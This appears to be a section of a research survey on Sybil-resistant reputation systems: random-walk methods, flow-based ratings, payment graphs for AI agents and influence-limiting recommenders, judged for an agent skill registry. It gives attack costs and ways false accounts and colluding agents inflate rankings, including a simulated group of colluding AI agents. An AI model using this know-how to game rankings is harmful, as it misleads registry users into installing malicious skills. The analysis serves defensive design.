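With Ana as the seed, trust can reach Mal only through Cal's link, so without that link Mal's accounts would score zero. In each round, about 0.0616 of the trust (0.8 × 0.154 / 2) crosses this attack edge. A walk that crosses it stays among Mal's accounts for five steps on average, because the chance of a restart is one in five at each step. The accounts' combined score is therefore about 5 × 0.0616, or 0.308, no matter how many false accounts Mal creates.

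Even so, 30.8% is a lot, and Mal outranks Ben and Cal. One reason is that the registry is tiny, so a single attack edge makes up a fifth of honest accounts' links. The other is that Mal's accounts link only to one another, which traps the walker until the next restart. If Mal had no false accounts and trusted nobody, so that a walker arriving there always restarted, Mal would score only 8.2%. A single false account raises that to 17.1%, though adding more doesn't raise it further. So, unlike maximum flow, seeded restarts are not value-sybilproof.

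Cao and colleagues saw the same weakness in simulations, where denser links among false accounts improved their EigenTrust ranks. EigenTrust also strongly favoured accounts near the seeds. In a simulated network with 10,000 honest accounts, five seeds and 10,000 attack edges, more than 9,400 of the honest accounts had trust scores too low to distinguish them from false ones.

### Short walks and the bounds they give

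Three later methods dropped the restart and kept the walks short. The first was SybilGuard, which Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2008) designed for networks without a central operator. Its links are mutual and represent strong real-world trust, such as between relatives or coworkers. An attacker can open any number of accounts but has to fool a real person to gain each attack edge, a link between a false account and an honest one.

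If there are n honest accounts and g attack edges, a walk of l steps from a randomly chosen honest account crosses an attack edge with probability at most g × l / n. With a million honest accounts and 1,000 attack edges, a 20-step walk has at most a 2% chance of reaching a false account.

SybilGuard uses random walks to let one account test another. Each account decides in advance which link a walk will leave by, depending on the link it arrived by. Two walks that cross the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on. An honest account accepts a stranger if enough of its own walks meet the stranger's. A false account's walk can meet a walk that stays among honest accounts only by crossing an attack edge, and all walks that cross the same attack edge then follow the same path. These walks can differ only in how many steps they have left, so if walks are w steps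 long, each attack edge lets in at most w false accounts.

Walks from two honest strangers must be long enough to meet, which takes about 2,000 steps in a network of a million accounts. SybilGuard can therefore accept about 2,000 false accounts per attack edge.

SybilLimit, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, cuts the number of false accounts accepted per attack edge to about 10. Each account takes many short walks instead of a few long ones, and the test compares only the last link of each walk. Some of the verifying account's walks will still cross attack edges, so SybilLimit also caps how many accounts each walk can admit.

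Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank for an operator that can see the whole network. It places all the trust on seeds and passes it along links for about log n rounds, stopping before much has crossed the attack edges. It then divides each account's trust by its number of links and ranks accounts by the result. In a small example with five honest accounts and four false ones, the honest accounts have between 30 and 48 units of trust per link after four rounds, and the false ones have between 5 and 18. If the process continued, every account would end up with 27 units per link.

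The bounds are as follows, where O(…) means that the number grows no faster than some constant times the expression in brackets.

| Method | False accounts per attack edge | With a million honest accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SybilGuard | O(√n log n) accepted | About 2,000, for up to about 15,000 attack edges |
| SybilLimit | O(log n) accepted | About 10, for up to about 100,000 attack edges |
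| SybilRank | O(log n) ranked above honest accounts | — |

An attacker would need about 500 attack edges (links between false and honest accounts) under SybilGuard, and nearly 100,000 under SybilLimit, for false accounts to outnumber a million honest ones. Yu and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can make the number of false accounts accepted per attack edge approach zero as the network grows. SybilRank's bound assumes that attack edges connect to honest accounts at random.

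### The trial at Tuenti

Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, which had 11 million users and 14 full-time employees who reviewed suspicious accounts. They used an August 2011 snapshot of all its friendships. They removed the links of accounts with an extremely high number of friends and set aside very new accounts, which have few links even when they are real. They then checked about 100 accounts by hand, spread across the network's main communities, and used those that passed as seeds.

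All of the 2,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were fake. Higher up, the researchers checked 100 random accounts from each block of 50,000. They estimated that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 accounts were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users reported. Above those 200,000 accounts, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to around 50% and then 10%. The researchers estimated that Tuenti's staff could find 180,000 fakes in about 570 hours with SybilRank, but would need 10,300 hours with user reports.

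SybilRank's result at Tuenti was impressive for a method that looked only at friendships. But Tuenti kept the total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders can't tell what share SybilRank missed. Cao and colleagues say it ranked fakes high if they had befriended many real users. The decision to set aside new accounts would also be hard to copy in a skill registry, where users most need help judging new publishers.

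A successor called Íntegro later overtook SybilRank at Tuenti. Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to befriend fake accounts and gives their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank there. Where the gap was that wide, at most about a tenth of the accounts SybilRank singled out can have been fake, because precision can't exceed 100%.

### Do honest users form one network?

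The bounds all assume that the honest part of the network is fast mixing, meaning that a random walk's endpoint is nearly independent of its starting point after a number of steps proportional to log n. If honest users form separate groups with few links between them, a short walk from one group rarely reaches the others, and the honest users in those other groups look like false accounts.

Yu and colleagues tested this on three real networks of up to nearly a million people and found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013), a later survey, reports poor results for many social networks. Longer walks would reach more honest users, but as *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017) points out, they also give trust more chances to reach false accounts. In the example of 1,000 attack edges among a million honest accounts, lengthening the walks from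 20 steps to 100 would raise the upper limit on that risk from 2% to 10%.

In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two other methods, and found that all four in effect look for the tightly linked community around a trusted account. This makes them less accurate when honest accounts form separate communities. To test this, they built a network of 512 honest accounts and attached 256 false ones to it with 40 links. They then gradually rewired the links between honest accounts to form two communities, keeping the number of links the same. By the end, all four methods identified honest accounts little better than guessing would. Across eight real networks, accuracy tended to be lower where community structure was stronger (correlation −0.81).

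An attacker who knows where the trusted account is in the network can be even more effective. When Viswanath and colleagues placed the attack edges (links between false and honest accounts) close to the trusted account in a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, the methods ranked false accounts above honest ones.

SybilRank, which came later, partly addresses this criticism because it can use seeds in every large community. In a simulation by Cao and colleagues with five communities, spreading 50 seeds across all five made the ranking more accurate than putting every seed in one. A skill registry probably has communities too, since its publishers write in different languages and for different host programs. Someone would have to find trustworthy seeds in each, and could easily miss small or recent communities.

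In their 2013 survey *SoK*, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues recommend a more modest aim than judging every account. A system would give each honest user a list, as long as the user needs, of the accounts most likely to be trustworthy. They propose computing this list with personalised PageRank, which restarts at the user's own account, much as EigenTrust restarts at seeds. This approach suits a registry fairly well because a search only has to return a few good skills. Like PathRank, though, it puts little-known honest publishers at a disadvantage.

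### Are attack edges hard to win?

The other assumption is that attackers can't get many honest people to link to them. Evidence against it came from Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users. Yang, Wilson and colleagues studied its fake accounts in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2014). Citing the team's earlier results, Cao and colleagues report that 660,000 fakes on Renren did not form tightly linked groups, and that 70% of the fakes the team had detected had no links to other fakes.

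Walk-based methods can do little about false accounts that have each befriended at least one real user. Each such friendship is an attack edge, so there are at least as many attack edges as false accounts, and a bound of ten false accounts per attack edge permits them all. Viswanath and colleagues found this in a simulation with an average of 789 attack edges and at most 1,000 additional false accounts. SybilGuard and SybilLimit flagged few of the false accounts because the number was within their bounds.

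Alvisi and colleagues say the best defences of the time were helpless against the crude attacks seen on Renren. They suggest catching such accounts first with simple checks of other network features, then using random walks for the rest. Cao and colleagues reply that Tuenti was different because people could join only by invitation, so every fake had a link to whoever invited it. They also found that fakes there did link densely to one another. Whether random walks work well on a site may therefore depend on how accounts there get their first links.

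Alvisi and colleagues also calculated how many attack edges would hide an attack completely. They took a Facebook network of 63,392 people and gave the attacker an exact copy of it made of false accounts, as in the proof that no symmetric ranking is safe. They joined the two halves with random attack edges and measured conductance, which is low when a large group has few links to the rest of the network. The real network had a conductance of about 0.020. The combined network's conductance was 0.005 with 8,119 attack edges, a clear sign that something was wrong, but 0.020 with 81,434, so this measure no longer revealed the attack. That is about 1.3 attack edges per honest person, which would be very hard to get if each one took real trust but easy if people accept requests from strangers.

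One way around the problem is to use the fact that people respond differently to requests from fake and real accounts. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a method tested at Facebook that does this with friend requests. After a few requests from each account, it had a better than 90% chance of rating a random new fake as more suspicious than a random new real user. A registry could use refusals in a similar way, for example by recording how often maintainers reject a newcomer's contributions.

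### Which links could a skill registry use?

All of these methods need a trust graph, and skill registries don't have an obvious one. Most of ClawHub's listings have no stars or comments, so a walk from the seeds along those links would never reach them, and they would all score zero. Four other kinds of link are possible, and some would be much easier for an attacker to get than others.

Follows are the weakest evidence of trust. Anyone can follow anyone, and although an attacker gains nothing by following honest users unless they follow back, many people do so out of politeness. GitHub users already trade stars, so they would presumably trade follows too. Viswanath and colleagues cite evidence that people who accept friend requests from almost anyone still exchange messages with only a few of their friends. A registry could therefore count a follow only if the two accounts had also worked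 together.

Shared maintenance is much closer to the strong trust that SybilGuard assumes, because letting somebody publish under one's name is risky. Jia Tan needed more than a year of useful work to get that kind of link from the maintainer of xz. Accepting a contribution shows far less trust, and AIR got its test skill into a popular repository in a few days. The drawback of shared maintenance is that many publishers work alone and would have no links.

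Package registries have plenty of dependency links, but an attacker's package can depend on any popular package without permission. SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SybilRank treat links as mutual, so each of these dependencies would count as an attack edge, and the attacker could create as many as they liked. To prevent this, a registry would have to let trust flow only from a package to its dependencies. With restarts at seeds, the empty packages that farmers published for tea.xyz rewards would then score nothing unless a package reachable from a seed depended on one of them.

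Account theft defeats trust links based on either shared maintenance or dependencies. Yu and colleagues count a hijacked honest account as one of the attacker's, which turns all its links to honest accounts into attack edges. When an attacker took over axios, 174,000 other packages depended on it. That is more attack edges than SybilLimit can tolerate in a network of a million honest accounts.

Verified use would cover the most skills. A registry could link an account to a skill once it had good evidence that the account ran it, such as the signed tokens that Orca Security recommends. False accounts can earn these tokens too, but with seeded restarts their links carry no trust until some reaches them from outside. The greater danger is that honest users also run malicious skills. Every trusted user who installed a TrojanPony copy and found that it worked would have given the attackers an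 attack edge. Verified use is therefore hard to forge but fairly easy to win by deception. Shared maintenance is harder to win but scarce, so a registry would probably want to combine the two and give shared maintenance more weight.

### AgentRank-UC, a test in simulation

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking for AI agents that call on one another, based on verified use. Their method, AgentRank-UC, calculates two scores with the PageRank formula. The usage score x follows links weighted by how often one agent calls another, and the competence score y also takes into account how well the calls went. The final score is proportional to

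xᵖ × y¹⁻ᵖ

where p, between 0 and 1, sets how much usage counts. An agent has to do reasonably well on both to rank high.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested this only in simulation. Their market had three kinds of task, and a group of 5 to 10 mediocre agents colluded by calling one another far more than they called anyone else. The table shows the group's share of the total score and the average true competence (from 0 to 1) of the ten highest-ranked agents outside the group. Each range covers the three tasks.

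| Ranking | Colluding group's share | Competence of the top ten others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usage only | 0.14–0.17 | 0.77–0.83 |
| AgentRank-UC | 0.11–0.12 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Competence only | 0.08–0.09 | 0.82–0.86 |

AgentRank-UC did better than ranking by usage alone, but ranking by competence alone gave the colluding group the smallest share and found better agents on two of the three tasks. In this test, counting usage mostly gave the group a signal it could exploit.

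A real attacker would also have an easier time than the simulated group, which inflated its number of calls but reported their outcomes honestly. False accounts could report that every call went perfectly, which would raise the competence score too. The proof that collusion has limited effect also assumes that the group can't change its competence score. Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose signed reports, confirmations from the agent that received the calls, and random audits of 1–5% of the links. These would catch invented calls, but two false accounts that actually call each other can produce matching records.

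AgentRank-UC also restarts uniformly over all agents by default. Krishanamachari and Rajesh present this as fair to newcomers because every new agent gets a minimum score before anyone has used it, but false accounts get the same minimum. The simulated group had a fixed size, so the test couldn't measure how its share would grow if it kept opening accounts. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest giving verified agents a larger share of the restarts, which would move the method towards seeded restarts but leave unverified newcomers with a smaller share.

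## How do flow-based ratings limit false votes?

Flow-based ratings give every link in a trust graph a fixed capacity, and each vote uses some of it. As with random walks from seeds, the attack edges limit an attacker's total gain, but here the limit can be stated in plain units, as one false vote per attack edge or one point of score for each dollar the attacker gives away.

### Maximum flow and minimum cut

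The maximum flow between two accounts is the most that can travel from one to the other without exceeding any link's capacity. A cut is a set of links whose removal would leave no route between the accounts. All flow must cross every cut, so it can't exceed the capacity of the smallest one, called the minimum cut. The maximum flow is equal to that capacity, a result known as the max-flow min-cut theorem.

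In an example from *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest agents to an attacker. The attacker creates four false accounts and sets the capacities among them to 1,000. The flow from the honest side to the attacker's side still cannot exceed 20, because all of it must cross the two links, and only honest agents can raise those links' capacities.

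To score accounts, Cheng and Friedman calculate the flow to each one separately. A voting system can instead send all the votes through the network together, so accounts behind the same link must share its capacity.

### SumUp and the vote collector

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents such a system, SumUp, designed for sites like the news aggregator Digg. A trusted account, the vote collector, gathers the votes on an article. Each vote needs one unit of capacity on every link along its path from the voter to the collector. If every link could carry only one vote, an attacker with ten attack edges could cast at most ten votes. But a collector with four links could then receive only four votes, however many honest people voted.

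SumUp lets the links near the collector carry more votes. The collector divides a number of tickets equally among its links. Each account that receives tickets keeps one and passes the rest to accounts one step farther out. With six tickets and two links, each neighbour gets three, keeps one and passes on two. Each link can carry one vote, plus one more for every ticket sent along it. The tickets soon run out, so links farther out can carry only one vote each. SumUp starts with 100 tickets and keeps doubling the number as long as the votes it collects exceed half the tickets.

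An attack edge outside the widened area lets in at most one false vote. If g attack edges are placed at random in a network of n accounts, the chance that at least one is inside the area is below g × tickets / n. With 100 attack edges, 1,000 tickets and a million accounts, that chance is below 10%.

Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on the social networks of YouTube and Flickr and on an artificial network, with 100 attack edges in each. SumUp let in about one false vote per attack edge and collected more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of users voted. On the same YouTube network, SybilLimit accepted about 30 false accounts per attack edge.

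The guarantee is much weaker if the attacker gets close to the collector. In a simulation where one of the collector's four links was an attack edge, the attacker cast 800 votes against 400 honest ones. To counter this, SumUp lets the collector report false votes. It then penalises every link on the route to the false voter, because an attacker can easily replace the voter's account. The first report cut the attacker's 800 votes to 97, and after 12 rounds SumUp had removed 90% of the attack edges.

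Tran and colleagues also ran SumUp on Digg's voting records, with the site's founder as collector. For 800 of the articles that Digg had marked as popular, SumUp collected less than half of the votes. They examined 30 of these articles and found signs of manipulation in 15, most often a large share of voters who had registered on the day the article appeared, but no obvious attack in the other 15. SumUp usually rejected votes because they came from accounts that nobody in the main network followed, which would also be true of many honest newcomers.

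Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove (2013) point out that SumUp can favour attackers over honest users. An honest person with five friends gets one vote, while an attacker with five attack edges can put a different account behind each and may get five. SumUp also does nothing about votes bought from real people. Their system, Iolaus, makes bought ratings less valuable by comparing each rating with the same user's other ratings, so five stars from somebody who has rated only one thing count for little.

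A limit of one false vote per attack edge works well on a site where articles get hundreds of votes, but it gives little protection on ClawHub, where most listings have no stars.

### Anduin and the price of a link

SumUp relies on friendships being hard to win. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments instead. Its data come from x402, a protocol that lets AI agents pay online services for each request. Agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar, and the payments appear on public blockchains. The dataset covers 66 million payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The median payment was one cent, and the total was only $6.1 million.

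The researchers did this work at Circle, which issues USDC, the stablecoin used in most of these payments. Circle also runs a marketplace, which its *Agent Marketplace* describes as a curated catalogue of services that accept USDC. The marketplace lists more than 900 endpoints for agents, according to The Paypers' *Circle launches agent discovery layer for USDC payments*. Circle therefore gains if people see payment records as a good guide to quality.

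Anduin's graph has buyers on one side and providers on the other. A link means that a buyer paid a provider within the past 90 days, and its weight is usually the amount. Suppose Ana wants to judge a provider she has never used. A route to it takes three steps:

1. from Ana to a provider she already pays;
2. from that provider to another buyer who pays it, called a co-user;
3. from the co-user to the new provider.

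A provider with no such route gets no rating from Ana's point of view. Every route begins with Ana's own payments, so an attacker can't create one just by moving money among false accounts.

### Scores of 4, 5 and 8

Anduin offers three ways to turn these routes into a score. In an example using figures from Ramji and colleagues, Ana has paid $4 to a weather service. Ben has paid $8 to the same service and $8 to a map service that Ana doesn't know. Cal has paid $1 to each service.

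| Rating | Calculation for the map service | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flow | Only $4 can leave Ana, so Ben and Cal share it | 4 |
| Sum | Ben and Cal can each draw on the full $4: Ben carries 4 and Cal carries 1 | 5 |
| Amplified | Ana's $4 counts twice, because two co-users paid both services, and Ben and Cal share the resulting 8 | 8 |

The flow rating is the ordinary maximum flow. It can't exceed Ana's total spending, so popular providers often tie at that limit. In Ramji and colleagues' test, it produced ties for 78% of buyers. The sum and amplified ratings separate providers better because a provider scores higher on them when several co-users have chosen it.

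Suppose Mal runs a malicious service that no honest buyer has ever paid. Every route from Ana to it must pass through one of Mal's false accounts, and a false account can become a co-user only by paying a provider that Ana already uses. If Mal's accounts pay m dollars to those providers, their payments form a cut with capacity m, so the flow rating can't exceed m. The amplified rating can't either, because multiplying Ana's capacity doesn't increase the capacity of this cut. In the sum rating, each false account contributes at most what it paid to Ana's providers, so the total is also at most m.

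Mal would have to pay the weather service more than $8 to beat the map service's amplified score of 8. Mal would need at least three accounts, because each one adds only $4 to the capacity leaving Ana, but 300 accounts would do no better than three. Payments from the false accounts to Mal's own service cost only transaction fees, because Mal gets the money back.

### The test on 813 buyers

Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from the 90 days up to 21 June and checked whether they predicted which new provider each buyer would pay first in the following 30 days. The test covered only 813 of 136,646 buyers, because the rest made no first payment to an established provider in that time. Each of the 813 had an average of 381 candidates. The researchers also calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to reach a given place in all 813 buyers' lists.

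| Ranking | Buyer's actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-five place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $138 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 |

Collaborative filtering here counts the co-users who have paid a provider, regardless of the amount. It predicted choices about as well as the amplified rating (they differed by roughly three buyers), but the amplified rating cost 23 times as much to defeat. For an agent that looks at five results, the last column matters more, and there the amplified rating costs only about 12 times as much to defeat. Another weighting raised the amplified rating's accuracy to 23.6%, but the attack costs in the table don't apply to it.

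Ranking by payments received predicted choices poorly, and it may not be as secure as its high price for first place in the table suggests. That price comes from about 12.8 million fees at 1.7 cents each, which the attacker may not have to pay. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that, for x402 payments on Base, one of the blockchains involved, the intermediaries who submit the payments cover the fees, which came to only about a quarter of a cent per payment. Anduin's prices should be more reliable, because they include real payments to honest providers, and Ramji and colleagues report that their results depend little on the exact fee.

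Ling and colleagues' findings also suggest that some of the buyers may not have been independent. Of 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, they classified 21.20% as fictitious, meaning that an account paid itself or the money never left a closed group. Another 63.78% stayed within clusters of linked accounts. These payments aren't necessarily fake, since a company that manages wallets for many customers can produce the same pattern. Ramji and colleagues removed self-payments, but they don't describe removing linked clusters. Some of the 813 buyers may therefore be accounts making scripted payments, which would be unusually easy to predict. That could affect all five rankings, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the 22.8% alone.

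The payment records don't show whether the service worked, so even a perfect prediction of where buyers go next wouldn't be evidence that they chose well.

### Is $8,259 a deterrent?

The developer who installed the fake Solidity extension lost about $500,000, or 60 times what it would cost an attacker to rank first for all 813 buyers. Ranking first for only the biggest spender, who had paid providers $12,612, would cost $291. Ranking first for the 79 biggest spenders would cost $5,490, and adding the other 734 buyers would cost only about $4 each. Adding them costs so little partly because most had spent little, and partly because one payment to a popular provider counts with every buyer who uses that provider. The attacker also receives the services it pays the honest providers for.

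These prices come from a very small market. Its 813 buyers had spent a total of $41,331, so first place cost the equivalent of 20% of that, and in a larger market an attacker would have to beat higher scores from honest providers. But what a thief can steal depends on what the victim's machine can access, which has little to do with how much its owner spends on online services. A rating that makes fraud unprofitable when purchases are one cent each may still be cheap to defeat for someone stealing passwords.

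### Honest service before an attack

Ramji and colleagues' proof assumes that the attacker owns no provider that the buyer already pays, and that no honest co-user has paid the service that the attacker is promoting. They defend the second assumption by arguing that such a payment would reflect genuine service. It may well do so, but the service can change afterwards, as the Paperclip skills did. An attacker who starts with a useful service gets a higher score from honest customers and also earns money from them.

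The attack is worse if Ana is one of those customers and has paid Mal's useful service $4. Mal then opens a hundred accounts, each of which pays $4 to that service and $4 to a new malicious one. Every dollar returns to Mal. The new service scores 400 under both the sum and amplified ratings, and the 200 payments cost $3.40 in fees at 1.7 cents each. The flow rating would still limit the new service's score to Ana's own total spending.

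*Bazaar*, an older system for online marketplaces by Post, Shah and Mislove, limits the loss from this problem. The paper describes eBay sellers who traded honestly for a while, then took payment for many goods they never shipped. Bazaar links people who have traded successfully and gives each link a capacity equal to the value of their trades. It flags a purchase if the maximum flow between buyer and seller is less than the price. During a purchase, it puts capacity equal to the price on hold, and it removes that capacity permanently if the buyer reports fraud. Sellers can therefore steal no more than the value of their earlier honest trade, however many accounts they use.

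### AgentValve and the money at risk

AgentValve adapts this idea to AI agents, using it to decide whether a payment may go ahead rather than to rank providers. An agent can pay a provider only if routes between them have enough unused capacity, and a program on the blockchain reserves that capacity until the agent gives feedback. Good feedback releases the capacity and adds a direct link from the agent to the provider, equal in value to the payment. Neutral feedback only releases the capacity, and bad feedback destroys it. New providers can get a first link from a seed by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity.

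At any moment, the total that honest agents could lose can't exceed the capacity of the links from them to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 false accounts. The amount at risk stayed the same, while two rules that turned total feedback or trading volume directly into spending limits put 10,000 times as much at risk. They fixed the capacity in advance, so the test mainly confirms the theorem and doesn't show how much capacity an attacker could win from real agents.

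AgentValve would also be expensive for small purchases. Approving even the simplest kind of payment on Ethereum costs about $0.04 to $0.21, while the median x402 payment is one cent. Honest agents may find no usable route for their payments. In a graph that Zhang and colleagues built from real Ethereum transactions, half of the requested payments failed even with the loosest settings they tried, and 44% would have failed however the system routed them. Malicious buyers can make usable routes scarcer by reserving capacity, waiting for the feedback period to end and reserving it again.

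For agent skills, the more serious limitation is that the bound covers only the money at risk at one time. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, if buyers don't notice a fraud before the feedback period ends, the attacker's capacity comes back and can be used again. Users may even leave good feedback for a skill that has secretly copied their passwords, which increases the attacker's capacity. The limit also applies to the payment, which may be a few cents, rather than to whatever the passwords unlock.

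### What could a registry of free skills use?

Free skills leave no payments to analyse. Even with payments, Anduin can't recommend anything to a buyer with no history, or rate a new provider until at least one co-user has paid it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from curated lists, and a single payment is then enough to produce some recommendations.

The guarantee would fail if the registry counted how many times an account has run a skill instead of how many dollars it has paid. An attacker can't recover money paid to an honest provider, but can run an honest free skill for almost nothing. False accounts could therefore run every popular skill and become co-users of nearly everyone. The registry would then work much like collaborative filtering, and attacking it would cost even less than $358.

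Counting days of use would be somewhat better. When Ramji and colleagues weighted links by the number of separate days on which a buyer had paid a provider, the amplified rating predicted 25.5% of choices, more than with any other weighting. A registry could likewise weight links by the number of days on which an account verifiably ran a skill. This would delay an attack more than limit it, because an attacker could build up days of use on a thousand accounts at the same time.

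A registry could also make endorsements scarce. Seeds would receive a fixed number and pass some on to people they trust, much as SumUp's collector hands out tickets. Endorsing a new skill would use one up, and false accounts would have only the endorsements that honest people gave them. The seeds could be chosen using evidence from outside the registry, as *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes for paid services. But a small group would have a lot of influence over which skills people see.

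A registry that used flow-based ratings would need a way to admit newcomers. Post and colleagues let existing users vouch for a friend by creating a link that both lose if the friend commits fraud, and they let people without friends in the marketplace put down a deposit. A registry could similarly let an established publisher vouch for a new one and lose endorsements if the newcomer's skill turned out to be malicious. The penalty would come only after somebody noticed the problem, which took three weeks for the Paperclip skills.

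## Can a registry learn whose recommendations to trust?

A registry without a usable trust graph can instead keep a record of how each account's past recommendations turned out. Accounts would gain influence over the ranking by recommending good skills and lose it by recommending bad ones. New accounts would start with almost no influence, much like the newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model. Two methods from the late 2000s work this way, with proven limits on the harm false accounts can do. Both depend on users soon finding out whether a recommendation was good, but users of malicious skills often don't.

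One reason to learn whose recommendations to trust is that few honest people vote on any one item. Yu, Shi and colleagues, in *DSybil* (2009), consider a network where each user has ten links and an attacker takes over 0.1% of the honest accounts. The number of attack edges then equals 1% of the number of users. SumUp limits false votes to about one per attack edge, so if only 1% of users vote on an item, the attacker could match them.

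### How the influence limiter works

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), summarise a method they had introduced a year earlier. It makes predictions for one user, or for a group who all receive the same recommendations. Suppose the user is Ana. For each skill, the system predicts how likely she is to find it good, and it adjusts the prediction as other people's ratings come in. It limits each rater's influence as follows:

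1. Every rater starts with a small allowance, c/n, where n is the number of false accounts the system must withstand and c is the total damage it can accept from them.
2. When someone rates a skill, the system moves its prediction only so far that, if the rating turns out to be wrong, the added error won't exceed the rater's allowance.
3. After Ana has tried the skill and given her verdict, the system adds any improvement in the prediction to the rater's allowance, or subtracts any damage.

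Over time, the harm a rater does can exceed the good it does by at most c/n, so n false accounts together can do at most c more harm than good.

In a simplified example, the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if Ana finds the skill good and 0 if she doesn't. Let c be 1 and n be 100, so Ben starts with an allowance of 0.01. The system predicts 0.5 for each skill before Ben rates it, and without a limit his approval would raise the prediction to 0.9. If Ana then disliked the skill, the error would be 0.81 instead of 0.25. That increase of 0.56 far exceeds Ben's allowance, so his first rating raises the prediction only to 0.51. If he is right, his allowance almost doubles. The table shows what happens if he keeps being right.

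| Ben's rating | Allowance beforehand | Prediction after his rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 0.010 | 0.51 |
| 3rd | 0.039 | 0.54 |
| 5th | 0.140 | 0.62 |
| 7th | 0.413 | 0.81 |
| 8th | 0.628 | 0.90 |

If Ben's first rating is wrong, he loses his whole allowance and can't influence Ana's recommendations again. If his eighth is wrong, he loses 0.56 and has 0.07 left.

A hundred false accounts can together add at most 1 to Ana's total error, as much as one completely wrong prediction. A thousand accounts with the same allowance could add 10, so the registry has to decide in advance how many false accounts to guard against.

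### What the protection costs honest raters

To guard against 1,000 false accounts instead of 100, the registry would start everyone at 0.001, and Ben would need about ten correct ratings, instead of seven, before his opinion counted fully. To guard against a million, he would need about 20. Resnick and Sami measure this delay as the information the system discards from each genuine rater, and show that the loss grows no faster than log(n/c).

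They also proved in 2008 that any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of log(n/c) from every genuine rater. A well-informed rater and a random guesser look alike until they have rated many items, so a system that limits guessers must also limit well-informed newcomers. If attackers can open unlimited accounts, the system has to discard all information from raters, which prevents manipulation but leaves it with nothing to base recommendations on.

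This loss is counted across all of a rater's ratings, so it matters little to somebody who rates a thousand skills, but somebody who rates five may never have much influence. Most users of a skill registry probably rate closer to five. The feedback that ClawHub collects has also become harder to study. Xiong and Zhang found that by June the site had stopped displaying the text of comments and showed only the number of comments.

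### How DSybil learns from each choice

DSybil, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, also keeps a separate record for each user. It treats every item as either good or bad, and it uses only votes in favour. Every account starts with no trust from Ana. With Yu and colleagues' settings, the rules amount to this:

- If an item's voters have a combined trust of at least 1, DSybil can recommend it. If no item qualifies, DSybil picks one at random.
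- If Ana likes an item whose voters had less than 1, those with no trust share 0.5 equally, and DSybil then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it.
- If Ana likes an item whose voters already had at least 1, nobody's trust changes.
- If Ana dislikes an item, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.

Suppose Ben and 999 false accounts all vote for a good item that DSybil happens to pick. Each ends up with a trust of 0.001, and Ben's trust must then double ten times before his vote alone is enough for a recommendation. With 999,999 false accounts, it would have to double 20 times, so a thousand times as many false accounts delay him by only ten more good recommendations.

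DSybil leaves trust unchanged when an item already has enough support, so attackers can't gain trust by voting for items it would have recommended anyway. But false accounts that already have some trust can deliberately push a good item past the support threshold to keep its honest voters from gaining trust.

Yu and colleagues proved that the expected number of bad recommendations is at most:

(1 + 2p) / (p × f) × D × log₂(4(W + M)), with the logarithm rounded up

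Here p is the share of items that are good, W is the largest number of honest votes on any one item, and M is the largest number of false votes on any one item. D is the smallest number of honest voters with Ana's tastes who together have voted for a share f of the good items. If half the items are good and five such voters have together voted for 60% of the good ones, the limit is 733 bad recommendations with a million votes per item and 1,067 with a billion. No method can improve on this limit by more than a constant factor.

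The formula doesn't depend on how many accounts an attacker has ever opened, but the registry still needs some way to limit how many of them can vote on a single item.

### The calculation for Digg

Yu and colleagues applied the formula to votes cast on the news site Digg from August 2007 to July 2008. The data covered 496,622 users and 36,103 stories, with an average of 1,239 votes per story. They assumed that only 1% of users shared Ana's tastes. Fewer than five of those users were still enough to cover 60% of the stories, because a few people voted on a very large number of them. If everybody had voted equally often, covering the same share would have taken about 240 users.

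Yu and colleagues then supposed that Ana reads 20 of 200 available stories each day. Digg's data contained no bad stories, so they added 100 invented ones a day to the 100 real ones. With up to 10 billion false votes on each story, at most about 12% of the recommendations Ana receives would be bad. If she had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, the limit would be about 6%, and after a month about 4%. (Without any attack, 1.3% were bad because other honest users had different tastes.) They calculated the limits because nobody knows the most damaging attack on DSybil. When they simulated three simpler attacks, all did less harm than the limits allow.

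According to the formula, doubling how often each honest user votes roughly halves the number of bad recommendations, while doubling the number of honest users makes little difference. This is a problem for ClawHub, where most listings have no stars or comments.

Twelve per cent is also a lot for a skill registry. It would give Ana about 870 bad stories over the year, and a malicious skill can do far more harm than a dull story.

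### When users don't notice the harm

Both methods need Ana to know whether a recommendation was good. The Paperclip skills were malicious for three weeks before Zenity Labs noticed them. During that time, a satisfied user would have called them good, and either method would have given more influence to the accounts that recommended them.

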